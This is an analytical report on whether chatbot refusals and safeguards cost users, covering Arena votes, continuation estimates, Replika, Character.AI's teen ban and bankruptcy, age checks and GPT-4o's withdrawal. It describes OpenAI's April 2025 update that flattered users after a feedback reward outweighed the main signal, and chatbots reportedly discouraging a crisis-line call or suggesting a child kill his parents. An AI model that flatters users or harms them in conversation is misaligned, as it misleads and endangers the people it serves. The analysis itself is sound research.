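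Whether moralising drives users away remains unknown. Li and colleagues analysed the text of refusals without asking anyone to react to it. Zheng's participants preferred a refusal with a reason to one without, but the experiment didn't compare moral reasons with other kinds, such as company policy.

### How far the votes carry over to products

Arena votes probably overstate how much a refusal bothers people in ordinary use. Voters see the refusal next to the other reply, so they often know what the refusal left out. Someone using a single chatbot sees only the refusal and may assume that every other chatbot would refuse too. Leaving a product also means giving up a familiar interface and perhaps a history of saved conversations, while casting a vote does not. We also can't tell from a lost vote whether the user would have sent another message.

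The format also can't measure the benefits of a safety reputation, because voters don't know which company made either model and so can't give it credit for being careful. For example, the data would not include a parent's decision to choose a chatbot for its strict filters.

Pasch notes that Arena users are self-selected and may not resemble the wider public. Many are enthusiasts who test what models will do, and someone who writes a risky prompt as a test may vote for whichever model answers it. They probably also see refusals more often than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails. Kireyev and Vitorino have used Arena data to model chatbots' market shares, and any such bias in the votes would affect their estimates.

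The votes are also on older models, from 2023 and early 2024, when refusals were often short and formulaic. In Li's tests, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Most newer models give a reason, and many offer an alternative. Going by Zheng's ratings, these changes should have made each refusal only slightly less unpopular.

### Would training on votes teach models to comply?

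Because people dislike refusals, reinforcement learning from human feedback could make chatbots less likely to refuse. Developers usually use people's choices to build a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This process can also teach chatbots to flatter users, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

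Reward models commonly turn a difference in scores into the chance that people prefer one reply to another, using the same formula as Zou's choice experiment. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 8% of votes and lost 51%. Ignoring ties, they won about 14% of the time, which the formula gives when a refusal scores 1.85 lower than the competing reply. For prompts flagged as illicit, refusals won 15% and lost 34%, which implies a gap of 0.82. Contests between two refusals can't explain why refusals lost more often than they won, since each contest adds one win and one loss. A reward model fitted only to these votes would therefore favour compliance even with illicit requests, though less strongly than with others.

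Developers can counteract this. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however much users would like it. Zheng and colleagues also tested five widely used reward models, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. When the user's motive was malicious, several gave their highest score to a flat refusal, the reply that people liked least. But on a second set of questions, which looked harmful, two of the reward models favoured full answers whatever the motive. A reward model's preferences evidently depend on the data and instructions used to create it, and user votes are only one possible input.

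A developer aiming for a higher Arena ranking would also gain little by eliminating refusals. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of replies, and each lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, so removing them all would raise an average model's overall win rate by roughly one point. Since 70% of them came in response to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag, a developer could get most of that point by answering requests that were probably harmless.

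## Whether refused users stop using the service

People who vote against a refusal may still keep using the chatbot that refused them. Kireyev examined 354,127 English conversations with 15 models and measured how often users sent another message after a refusal. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal made users less likely to continue the conversation, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Hardly anyone has published data that follow refused users for weeks, so it is mostly unknown whether they later stopped using the service.

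### How chance makes a fair comparison possible

The conversations come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from April to August 2023 on a research demonstration site where users picked a model from a list. WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and Kireyev's sample from it covers April 2023 to July 2025.

The method relies on the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which sometimes decides whether they refuse a request. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), between 12% and 24% of test prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and answers across repeated attempts at the randomness setting used for nearly all of WildChat. Most prompts drew a refusal every time, so chance matters mainly for borderline requests.

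One such request in WildChat was for the synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. The identical prompt appears in ten conversations with GPT-4-Turbo, which refused nine times and wrote the synopsis once.

Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01 for risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. This low threshold removes most harmless prompts, which score almost zero, but keeps a lot of mild material. A refusal here is any reply that declines the request, even if the reason is that the model can't do it.

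The effect that Kireyev estimates is

effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T is 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, Y(0) is 1 if the user would do so after an answer, and E means the average. The effect is the share of refused users who continued, minus the share of those same users who would have continued if the model had answered. Kireyev can get the first share from the logs but has to estimate the second, because the model's first reply to these users was a refusal.

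### Matching and the doubly robust estimate

Matching is one way to estimate the missing share. A program converts each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then tries to pair each refused prompt with a very similar one that the same model answered and that has a similar risk score. But most refused prompts have no close match. For the model Vicuna-13b, 537 refusals produced only 61 pairs.

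Kireyev's main estimate therefore uses all the conversations. One statistical model predicts p, the chance that a user would continue after an answer, from the content of the prompt. Another predicts r, the chance that the chatbot would refuse that prompt. The estimate combines them:

effect = [sum over refused conversations of (Y − p) − sum over answered conversations of w × (Y − p)] ÷ number of refusals

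Here Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise, and w is r ÷ (1 − r). The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second sum corrects for errors in p, giving most weight to answered prompts that closely resemble refused ones. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, with enough data, the result is right if either p or r is right.

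In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, p was 0.293 and the user left, which adds −0.293 to the first sum. The user who got the synopsis also left, although p was 0.371. This suggests that p is too high for such prompts, so the second sum raises the total by 0.37. The two predictions differ because Kireyev trains the statistical model on a different part of the data each time. Adding up all 36,410 conversations with this version of GPT-4-Turbo and dividing by the 5,943 refusals gives a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

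Both methods assume that nothing except the prompt's content and risk score affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. People testing a model's limits, for instance, may write in a distinctive style that these measures don't capture. Kireyev calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 most precise cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts, but a weaker factor could overturn the other results.

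### How many fewer users continue

Some models appear in more than one dataset, so the 15 models give 19 model-and-dataset pairs. Thirteen pairs had enough data for a precise estimate. Seven of these showed a statistically significant loss, and six showed no distinguishable effect.

| Model and dataset | Change in share continuing (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
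| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
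| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

These losses are large compared with the share of users who would have continued after an answer. Kireyev's sensitivity analysis implies that about 18% of the refused users in GPT-4o's general traffic would have continued if they had received an answer, but about 10.5% continued after the refusal. Refusals therefore ended about two-fifths of the conversations that would otherwise have continued, and about half for the first GPT-4.

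The six results without a distinguishable effect don't all show that refusals were harmless. GPT-4o-mini's result on risky traffic is inconclusive because the interval includes a loss of 11.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini's estimate is very precise, but by the same calculation fewer than 2% of its refused users would have continued even after an answer, so refusals could have driven away very few of them. Llama-13b is the only model in the table without chat or safety training, and Kireyev takes its result as a hint that users react to the refusals of safety-trained models in particular. That contrast is shaky because Llama-13b showed a small loss of 2.4 points when a different program labelled the refusals.

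Refusals lowered continuation by 17.4 points in the first of the three GPT-4 releases, 13.4 in the second and 9.8 in the third. OpenAI may have made its refusals less off-putting, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and each release had different users. As a share of the users who would otherwise have continued, the losses were 51%, 49% and 32%, so by this measure nearly all of the improvement came with the last release. The wording of refusals may matter too. For the November 2023 model, short refusals lowered continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. These intervals also overlap, but the difference is consistent with the experiment in which participants rated explained refusals slightly above flat ones.

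Each GPT-4o refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 in risky traffic. Because the model was the same, Kireyev concludes that the loss depends partly on who the users are. However, the labels exaggerate the contrast, because both estimates cover only prompts that scored above 0.01 for risk, and the typical prompt scored slightly lower in the risky sample (0.14) than in the general one (0.18). Part of the gap arises because fewer users in the risky sample would have continued without a refusal (about 10%, against 18% in the general sample), and the rest could be due to chance.

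Strict models are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few answers for comparison. The data had too few refusals from an early version of Claude, so Kireyev has no precise estimate for any Claude model. Neither dataset's sample includes Gemini or Grok.

### Why raw comparisons usually overstate the loss

In the raw data for Koala-13b, a chatbot built by university researchers, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users who got an answer. After adjustment, the difference was 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. The difference shrank because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model replies.

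Refused users can be less likely to continue than answered users even when refusals have no effect. Suppose 100 people ask for an offensive joke and 100 ask for help with code, and 10% of the first group and 40% of the second send another message whatever the reply. The model refuses 80 of the joke requests and answers everything else. Of the 80 refused users, 8 (10%) continue. Of the 120 answered users, 42 (35%) continue. The 25-point gap arises because people who asked for a joke were less likely to continue anyway.

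The error can also go the other way. In the risky sample, users whom GPT-4o-mini refused were 2 points more likely to continue than the others, but after adjustment they were an estimated 5 points or so less likely to continue.

### Users who persist

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model whose users may have been more likely to continue after a refusal, but the interval of −5.9 to +22.2 points is too wide to be sure. Much of the apparent increase came from the same people returning to the same request. When Kireyev matched refused prompts only with other users' prompts, the matched estimate fell from 7.0 points to 1.9.

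Kireyev also had a language model classify what refused users wrote when they continued. Across the 13 precise cases, 78% of the messages containing text pursued the refused request, 10% moved to a new topic and 8% complained, compared with 1% that complained after an answer. Kireyev suggests that persistent users treat a refusal as an obstacle, some because they are determined to get what they asked for and others because they are testing the model.

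A follow-up message is therefore a poor sign of satisfaction, and this seems to be true of chatbot use in general. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people reported on their own conversations, participants judged 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts to be failures, compared with 12% of those with a single prompt.

Counting messages probably understates how much refusals reduce satisfied use, because refused users who try again count as having continued, while satisfied users who stop after a full answer count as lost. Satisfied use could fall considerably more than the number of messages.

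### What the losses add up to

The total effect on a product depends on how often its model refuses:

conversations lost = conversations × refusal rate × loss per refusal

In general traffic, users were 7.6 percentage points less likely to continue a conversation after GPT-4o refused a request. If a chatbot with the same drop refuses once in 2% of 100,000 conversations, 152 fewer conversations continue (2,000 × 0.076), or about 0.15% of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other refusal rates, using the smallest significant drop, GPT-4o's drop in general traffic and the largest drop.

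| Refusal rate | Loss of 2.9 points | Loss of 7.6 points | Loss of 17.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 12 | 30 | 70 |
| 1% | 29 | 76 | 174 |
| 2% | 58 | 152 | 348 |
| 5% | 145 | 380 | 870 |

These figures are illustrative because they assume every refusal causes the losses measured on somewhat risky prompts. Users may react more strongly when a model refuses a harmless request, as Pasch's analysis of Arena votes suggested.

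Refusal rates vary with the task and the users. In *HealMed* (2026), four commercial models refused between 0% and 0.44% of open-ended medical questions. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports refusals in about 2.5% of LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of WildChat replies, whereas Kireyev's labels give 4.2% for GPT-4o in WildChat's general traffic. Newer safeguards can intervene about as often. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early Anthropic figure implying that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker model. Those users still got an answer, so a switch presumably loses fewer users than a refusal does.

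How often a model refuses can affect user losses more than how strongly users react to each refusal. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 4% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's sample, while the November version refused 16%. Multiplying these rates by the loss per refusal gives about 7 lost continuations per 1,000 risky conversations for the March version and 22 for the November version, even though each refusal by the November version drove away fewer users.

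Even if a chatbot refuses in few conversations, many of its users can encounter a refusal. If refusals were spread evenly, someone who had 50 conversations a month with a chatbot that refused in 2% of them would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal that month. But refusals are concentrated among people who make risky requests, so most users see fewer and some see many. Kireyev's estimates cover only the first reply in a conversation and can't show whether a person's tenth refusal matters more than the first.

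### From one conversation to leaving for good

Kireyev warns against assuming that these losses would be the same size for consumer products. Visitors to the two sites were often enthusiasts and testers, and they used the models for free. The newest model in the data dates from April 2025, before OpenAI began replacing many refusals with limited answers.

Experience at other online services suggests that short-term reactions are a useful but imperfect guide to long-term ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, most of them from large online platforms. They agreed that a change which raises or lowers use in a short experiment usually does the same in the long run. At Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of experiments. But even a two-week experiment covers much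 more of a user's behavior than one further message.

The experts found reversals more common when a platform changes the quality of its content, which may be the closest parallel to adding a safeguard. Bing once deliberately showed people worse search results. They first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually came back less often. Chatbot users who keep trying after a refusal could also come back less often over time. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years, which suggests that a safeguard might instead reduce the number of messages a chatbot receives at first but keep more users later. None of these experiments involved chatbot refusals.

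*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on continued chatbot use. It analysed 10,536 messages that 36 American undergraduates sent over about a year. Students used ChatGPT less in weeks after it had more often told them that it couldn't do something. The drop was about as large as after weeks in which they had expressed frustration. Yet students who were told this more often also took longer to stop using ChatGPT altogether. One student asked it to answer a job-interview question, was told that it had no personal qualifications, asked for advice instead and got a usable outline. Another replied with an insult and ended the conversation.

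Refusals went with longer use, but so did wrong answers, probably because committed students encountered more of both. The link therefore doesn't show that refusals keep students loyal. Most of the refusals also occurred because the chatbot was unable to help, for example because it had no access to current information. People may react differently when a chatbot could help but won't.

Only one published experiment compares how many people return weeks later to a chatbot with and without a filter, and it is old and poorly documented. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, assigned new users of the companion app Chai to different models and counted how many returned after 30 days. One model's return rate was 34.5% above that of the company's baseline model with a filter against unsafe messages, and 27.6% above it without the filter. The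 filtered version kept about 5% more users than the unfiltered one.

In the same experiment, however, a model that the company had trained only on safe examples raised the return rate by 20.6%, less than the unfiltered model trained on all the examples. Lu and colleagues, who worked for the company, gave no group sizes or margins of error, so either difference could be due to chance. They also didn't describe what users saw when the filter was triggered. If users couldn't tell that it had replaced a reply, the experiment provides little evidence about visible safeguards.

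Some refused users take their request to another product. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes people who sought mental-health support from chatbots. One participant came to accept a refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe", while another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimate from Arena votes that stricter moderation by proprietary models helps lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. If so, the leading companies lose particular requests, but they may or may not lose the customers who make them.

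Researchers could use WildChat for a first test of whether refused users return. It records the time of each conversation and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, so they could compare how many people came back in the following weeks after the chatbot refused a request by chance and after it answered one by chance. The result would be rough because people change addresses and many would use other chatbots that WildChat doesn't record. Companies with user accounts could run the same comparison far more accurately.

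## Limits added by the companion apps Replika and Character.AI

Safeguards may drive more users away from companion apps than from general assistants, because people grow attached to a character and notice when it changes. Two large companion apps have removed features their users valued. In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, then restored it for existing users within two months. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s, and less than a year later it filed for bankruptcy. Character.AI had been spending far more on computing than it earned since long before the ban, so the ban probably wasn't the main cause of the bankruptcy.

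### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

A Replika user creates a companion and may talk to it for years. In early 2023 the app had about two million users, of whom about 250,000 paid, according to Reuters. Paying users could have a romantic relationship with their companion, including erotic role-play, which the app's maker, Luka, had advertised.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because Replika had no real age check to keep children out. That month, users around the world found that their companions now deflected sexual advances. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, described the new filters as a safety measure. Many users wrote that they had lost a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka let everyone who had signed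 up before 1 February return to the earlier version, but didn't give newer users that choice.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. Users felt the update had changed who their companion was, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn the old companion more and value the new one less. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

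Attachment might make people leave in grief when the companion changes, or it might keep them paying for a product they now dislike. De Freitas and colleagues measured feelings, so their results don't show which was more common.

Luka evidently thought the anger mattered, since it partly reversed the change. It could also have made a fair estimate of how many users it lost to the filter. People who joined in the last days of January 2023 got erotic role-play back, while those who joined a few days later did not, and the two groups were probably similar in other ways. Luka could have compared how many of each were still using the app six months later, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

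### Character.AI's lawsuits and teen safeguards

Character.AI users talk to characters based on anime, films and celebrities, or create their own. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired both founders, according to *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

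In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with the app's chatbots, which she described in the lawsuit as grooming and sexual abuse. At the time, Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 and claimed the app was safe for them. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that soon after the lawsuit, reporters found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

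Two families in Texas also sued Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot suggested to one child that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers, a notice after an hour of use, and more prominent reminders that characters aren't real people. It added weekly activity summaries for parents in 2025. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told TechCrunch in October 2025 that the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of such changes. This is unusually direct testimony that safeguards drove users away, but Anand gave no figures. The company was also facing lawsuits over children, which gave it a reason to stress how much it had given up to protect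 them.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. They would still be able to use characters to make videos and stories. To enforce the rule, the company combined its own system for estimating age with outside tools, including some from the identity-checking firm Persona. It cited questions from regulators as one reason for the ban. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children.

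The company said it had about 20 million monthly users, about 10% of them under 18. State attorneys general later found a similar share among American accounts, with 2.1 million of about 21.6 million belonging to people who had given an age under 18. Both figures rely on the age people entered, so minors who claimed to be adults were counted as adults, and the true share was probably higher.

### How teenagers reacted

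Many teenagers were upset, as the company had expected. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that it gave some of the heaviest users a grace period of several weeks, with an hour of chat a day, to "help minimize disruption". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing the company, welcomed the ban but told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become dependent.

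The most systematic evidence on how teenagers see these apps is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. The posts cover many apps, so they aren't a survey of reactions to Character.AI's ban, but app changes and service interruptions were recurring topics. Some posters felt guilt, grief or distress even though they knew their companion was artificial.

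In the same posts, some teenagers described emotional dependence, neglected schoolwork and difficulty stopping, which suggests that not all of them simply wanted unrestricted access. The posts show that a young person can mourn a companion and also want to stop using it. Daily use by these teenagers is poor evidence that they are better off with the product, or even that they want to keep using it. Namvarpour and colleagues searched specifically for posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse, so their sample can't show how common these problems are.

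### Users, time and revenue after the ban

Character.AI shut teenagers out, so their loss isn't evidence of their preferences. Adults could still chat but had to accept age checks, so what happened to their numbers is more useful evidence. The company doesn't appear to have published monthly figures for either group. The best available comparison is between what its managers said in 2025 and what its new chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the 2026 figures from Adams's sworn declaration.

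| | 2025, before the ban | 2026, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | about 20 million | about 12 million |
| Daily time per active user | 75 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Monthly revenue | about $2.5 million | $5.3 million |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

The number of users seems to have fallen by 8 million, or 40%. If 10% of the original 20 million were minors, losing all of them would explain only a quarter of the fall. The rest would have to come from adults leaving, minors who had claimed to be adults leaving, or a difference in how the company counted users.

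The user figures may well have been counted differently. Adams's declaration doesn't specify whether the company measured the 12 million before or after the ban. In the same week, state attorneys general told the court that the app had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Another company filing mentions about 163 million users, but that number includes everyone who has ever had an account, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026).

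Another claim is that Character.AI's monthly users fell from a peak of 28 million to 20 million. No primary source appears to support the 28 million figure. Even if it is right, the ban can't have caused the fall, because the app already had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, nine months before the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The first lawsuits and the restrictive teen model came before February 2025, so they could have contributed.

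Time per user appears to have risen from 75 to 120 minutes a day, but the average could have risen this much without anyone using the app more. If half of all users spent 30 minutes a day on it and the other half spent 120, the average would be 75. If all the lighter users then left, it would rise to 120. Something like this may have happened, since people strongly attached to their characters would put up with more advertisements and age checks than casual visitors would.

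Outside estimates of time spent differ a lot from the company's. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated that in the three months before the ban, American visitors to the website made 26 visits a month of about 18 minutes each, or roughly 16 minutes a day. The company's average presumably included the mobile app, where people may spend much longer.

Revenue roughly doubled. Most of the increase came from advertising, which Character.AI had introduced only in mid-2025, but subscriptions also grew, from about $2 million a month in 2025 (total revenue minus advertising) to $2.8 million in August 2026. Adams attributed the growth in subscriptions since early 2024 to marketing and other efforts. Revenue might have grown more without the ban, but it still reached a record nine months later. Teenagers probably accounted for a smaller share of revenue than of users, since many have no way to pay on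 their own.

It is unknown whether rival apps gained the users that Character.AI lost. The companion-app blog RoboRhythms argues that users had better alternatives than two years earlier, but it gives no data on how many switched. Finding out would require following the same people across apps.

### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection, a form of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Adams's declaration is more specific. The following table combines figures from Rijo with figures that 404 Media took from the declaration, as repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 averages are the totals for January to August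 divided by eight.

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue in the best month | $5.3 million |

In Character.AI's best month, revenue fell $4.2 million short of the average monthly cost of computing and salaries. That shortfall was about half of the company's total loss of $8–9 million a month. The rest came from other expenses, including marketing and legal fees. Lawsuits therefore made the losses worse but can't explain them. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

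The gap had been much wider before the ban. In January 2024, subscriptions brought in $0.6 million, while computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year. A company can survive such losses as long as investors cover them, as they do for several larger AI companies. Litigation probably did the most damage by threatening this funding. Adams told the court that potential investors were worried about the lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He also said that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Many employees resigned because they doubted that it would survive.

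To cut costs, Character.AI stopped developing its own models from scratch and adapted cheaper open-weight ones instead. Users complained that a new set of models called Pipsqueak 2 seemed "lobotomized" and tended to narrate the action without taking much part in the dialogue, according to an earlier 404 Media article. The app also filled with advertisements and promoted a new video feature over ordinary chat. Disney had demanded in September 2025 that the company stop using Disney characters.

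All these changes came within about a year of the ban, and the same users who complained about the models and advertisements also complained about new filters and age verification. An adult who left in early 2026 might have left for any of these reasons. If 8 million people did leave, the available figures can't show how many left because of safeguards.

### What would have happened without the safeguards

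Keeping teenagers probably wouldn't have saved the company, because it was losing money on its average user. In 2026 it had 12 million monthly users. Computing cost about 58 cents per user per month, while revenue, even at a record high, was only 44 cents. If two million minors had stayed and resembled the average user, they would have added about $0.9 million a month in revenue and $1.2 million in computing costs, increasing the monthly loss by about $0.3 million.

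This calculation is rough, because additional users may cost less to serve than the average one, but teenagers may chat for longer, pay less and attract fewer advertisers. For the teenagers to have closed the gap between revenue and the cost of computing and salaries, each would have had to bring in over $2 a month more than they cost to serve, which is almost five times the average user's revenue.

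Continuing to offer teenagers open-ended chat would also have increased the legal risk. The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in early 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). After that, a lawsuit over any new death or injury of a young user would have been harder to defend, because the company would have known of the danger and kept the feature. Keeping it would also have done little to reassure investors already worried about litigation.

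But the ban came too late to remove the risk. The lawsuits concerned earlier conversations, and dozens of states were still investigating almost a year after the ban. Strong safeguards in 2023 might have prevented some of the alleged harm, and therefore some of the lawsuits. They might also have slowed the growth that attracted investors, since the app was popular with children from the start. A company in that position gains users immediately by omitting safeguards and pays the legal costs years later, when it may no longer be able to afford them.

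The terms of the bankruptcy sale suggest that underage users had become a burden. On 2 December 2026, the company announced that a buyer backed by an investment firm had bid more than $32 million for the app, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and for certain legal claims. The buyer plans to keep the app running but won't receive under-18s' accounts, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval, and forty-two attorneys general had moved to block it, citing the privacy of children's conversations.

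### Age checks and adult users

A rule that excludes minors affects adults too, because a company has to find out who is an adult. It can ask users for their age, estimate it from behaviour, or demand a document or a face scan. Users can easily lie when asked. Estimation bothers few people directly, but it makes mistakes, and correcting them usually requires a document or a face scan. Age checks can also lift restrictions for adults. OpenAI, which estimates ages for ChatGPT, has planned to use age checks to give adults access to content it withholds from teenagers.

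Anthropic's consumer terms have long required Claude's users to be at least 18. It tightened this restriction in September 2026, according to *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) from The AI Downside, a blog that collects complaints about AI products. Users on the technology forum Hacker News immediately began discussing whether they would have to show identification. One wrote that if so, "I'll simply cancel and use an open model". Another objected that an ID would give Anthropic their name and address, which it couldn't work out from their conversations.

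These comments are stated preferences from a few technically minded people, and the one who threatened to cancel was barely using the subscription. But the comments fit Zou's finding that users would pay most to keep staff from reading their conversations, because an ID check attaches a legal name to those conversations. The commenters object to the method of enforcement, so an adult who leaves over an ID check may not mind keeping children out.

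The number of adults lost therefore depends heavily on how many a company asks for proof:

adults lost = adults × share asked for proof × share who leave when asked

Suppose an app has 18 million adult users, and one in five would leave rather than show ID. If the company requires ID from everyone, it loses 3.6 million adults. If it estimates ages first and wrongly classes 5% of adults as minors, it asks only those 900,000 for ID and loses 180,000, or 1% of all adults. The one-in-five and 5% figures are invented, but the comparison shows why companies prefer estimation and why complaints about ID checks can be loud even when few users leave.

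Pornography sites provide better evidence on how people respond to age checks. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared American states with and without laws requiring these sites to verify ages. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by about half. Searches for a large site that did not comply rose by about half, and those for software that hides a user's location rose by about a quarter.

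The data cover searches rather than visits, and part of the shift was involuntary because Pornhub blocked all access in many of these states. Chatbot users may also have more to lose by switching. But some adults will choose a similar product that doesn't check ages if one is available, so a company is likely to lose more users if it is the only one checking ages than if its rivals all have to do the same.

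## ChatGPT's withdrawal of GPT-4o and its plans for adult content

People also grow attached to general assistants. When OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users mourned it much as Replika users had mourned their companions, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model for good in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Despite the loud protest, there is little sign that many people left ChatGPT over the model's removal.

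Safety was only part of the dispute. GPT-4o tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, a fault known as sycophancy, which OpenAI had tried to reduce in later models. The company had also begun passing emotional conversations to more cautious models, whichever model the user had picked. Withdrawing GPT-4o also took away a product that people had built habits around. Any one of these changes could have angered users on its own.

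### How a flattering update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

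A change in training partly caused the sycophancy. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

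Here w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.8 (these numbers are invented). If w is 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.64, so training favours the honest reply. If w is 0.5, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training favours the flattering reply. The preference flips once w passes 0.4, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

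Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call".

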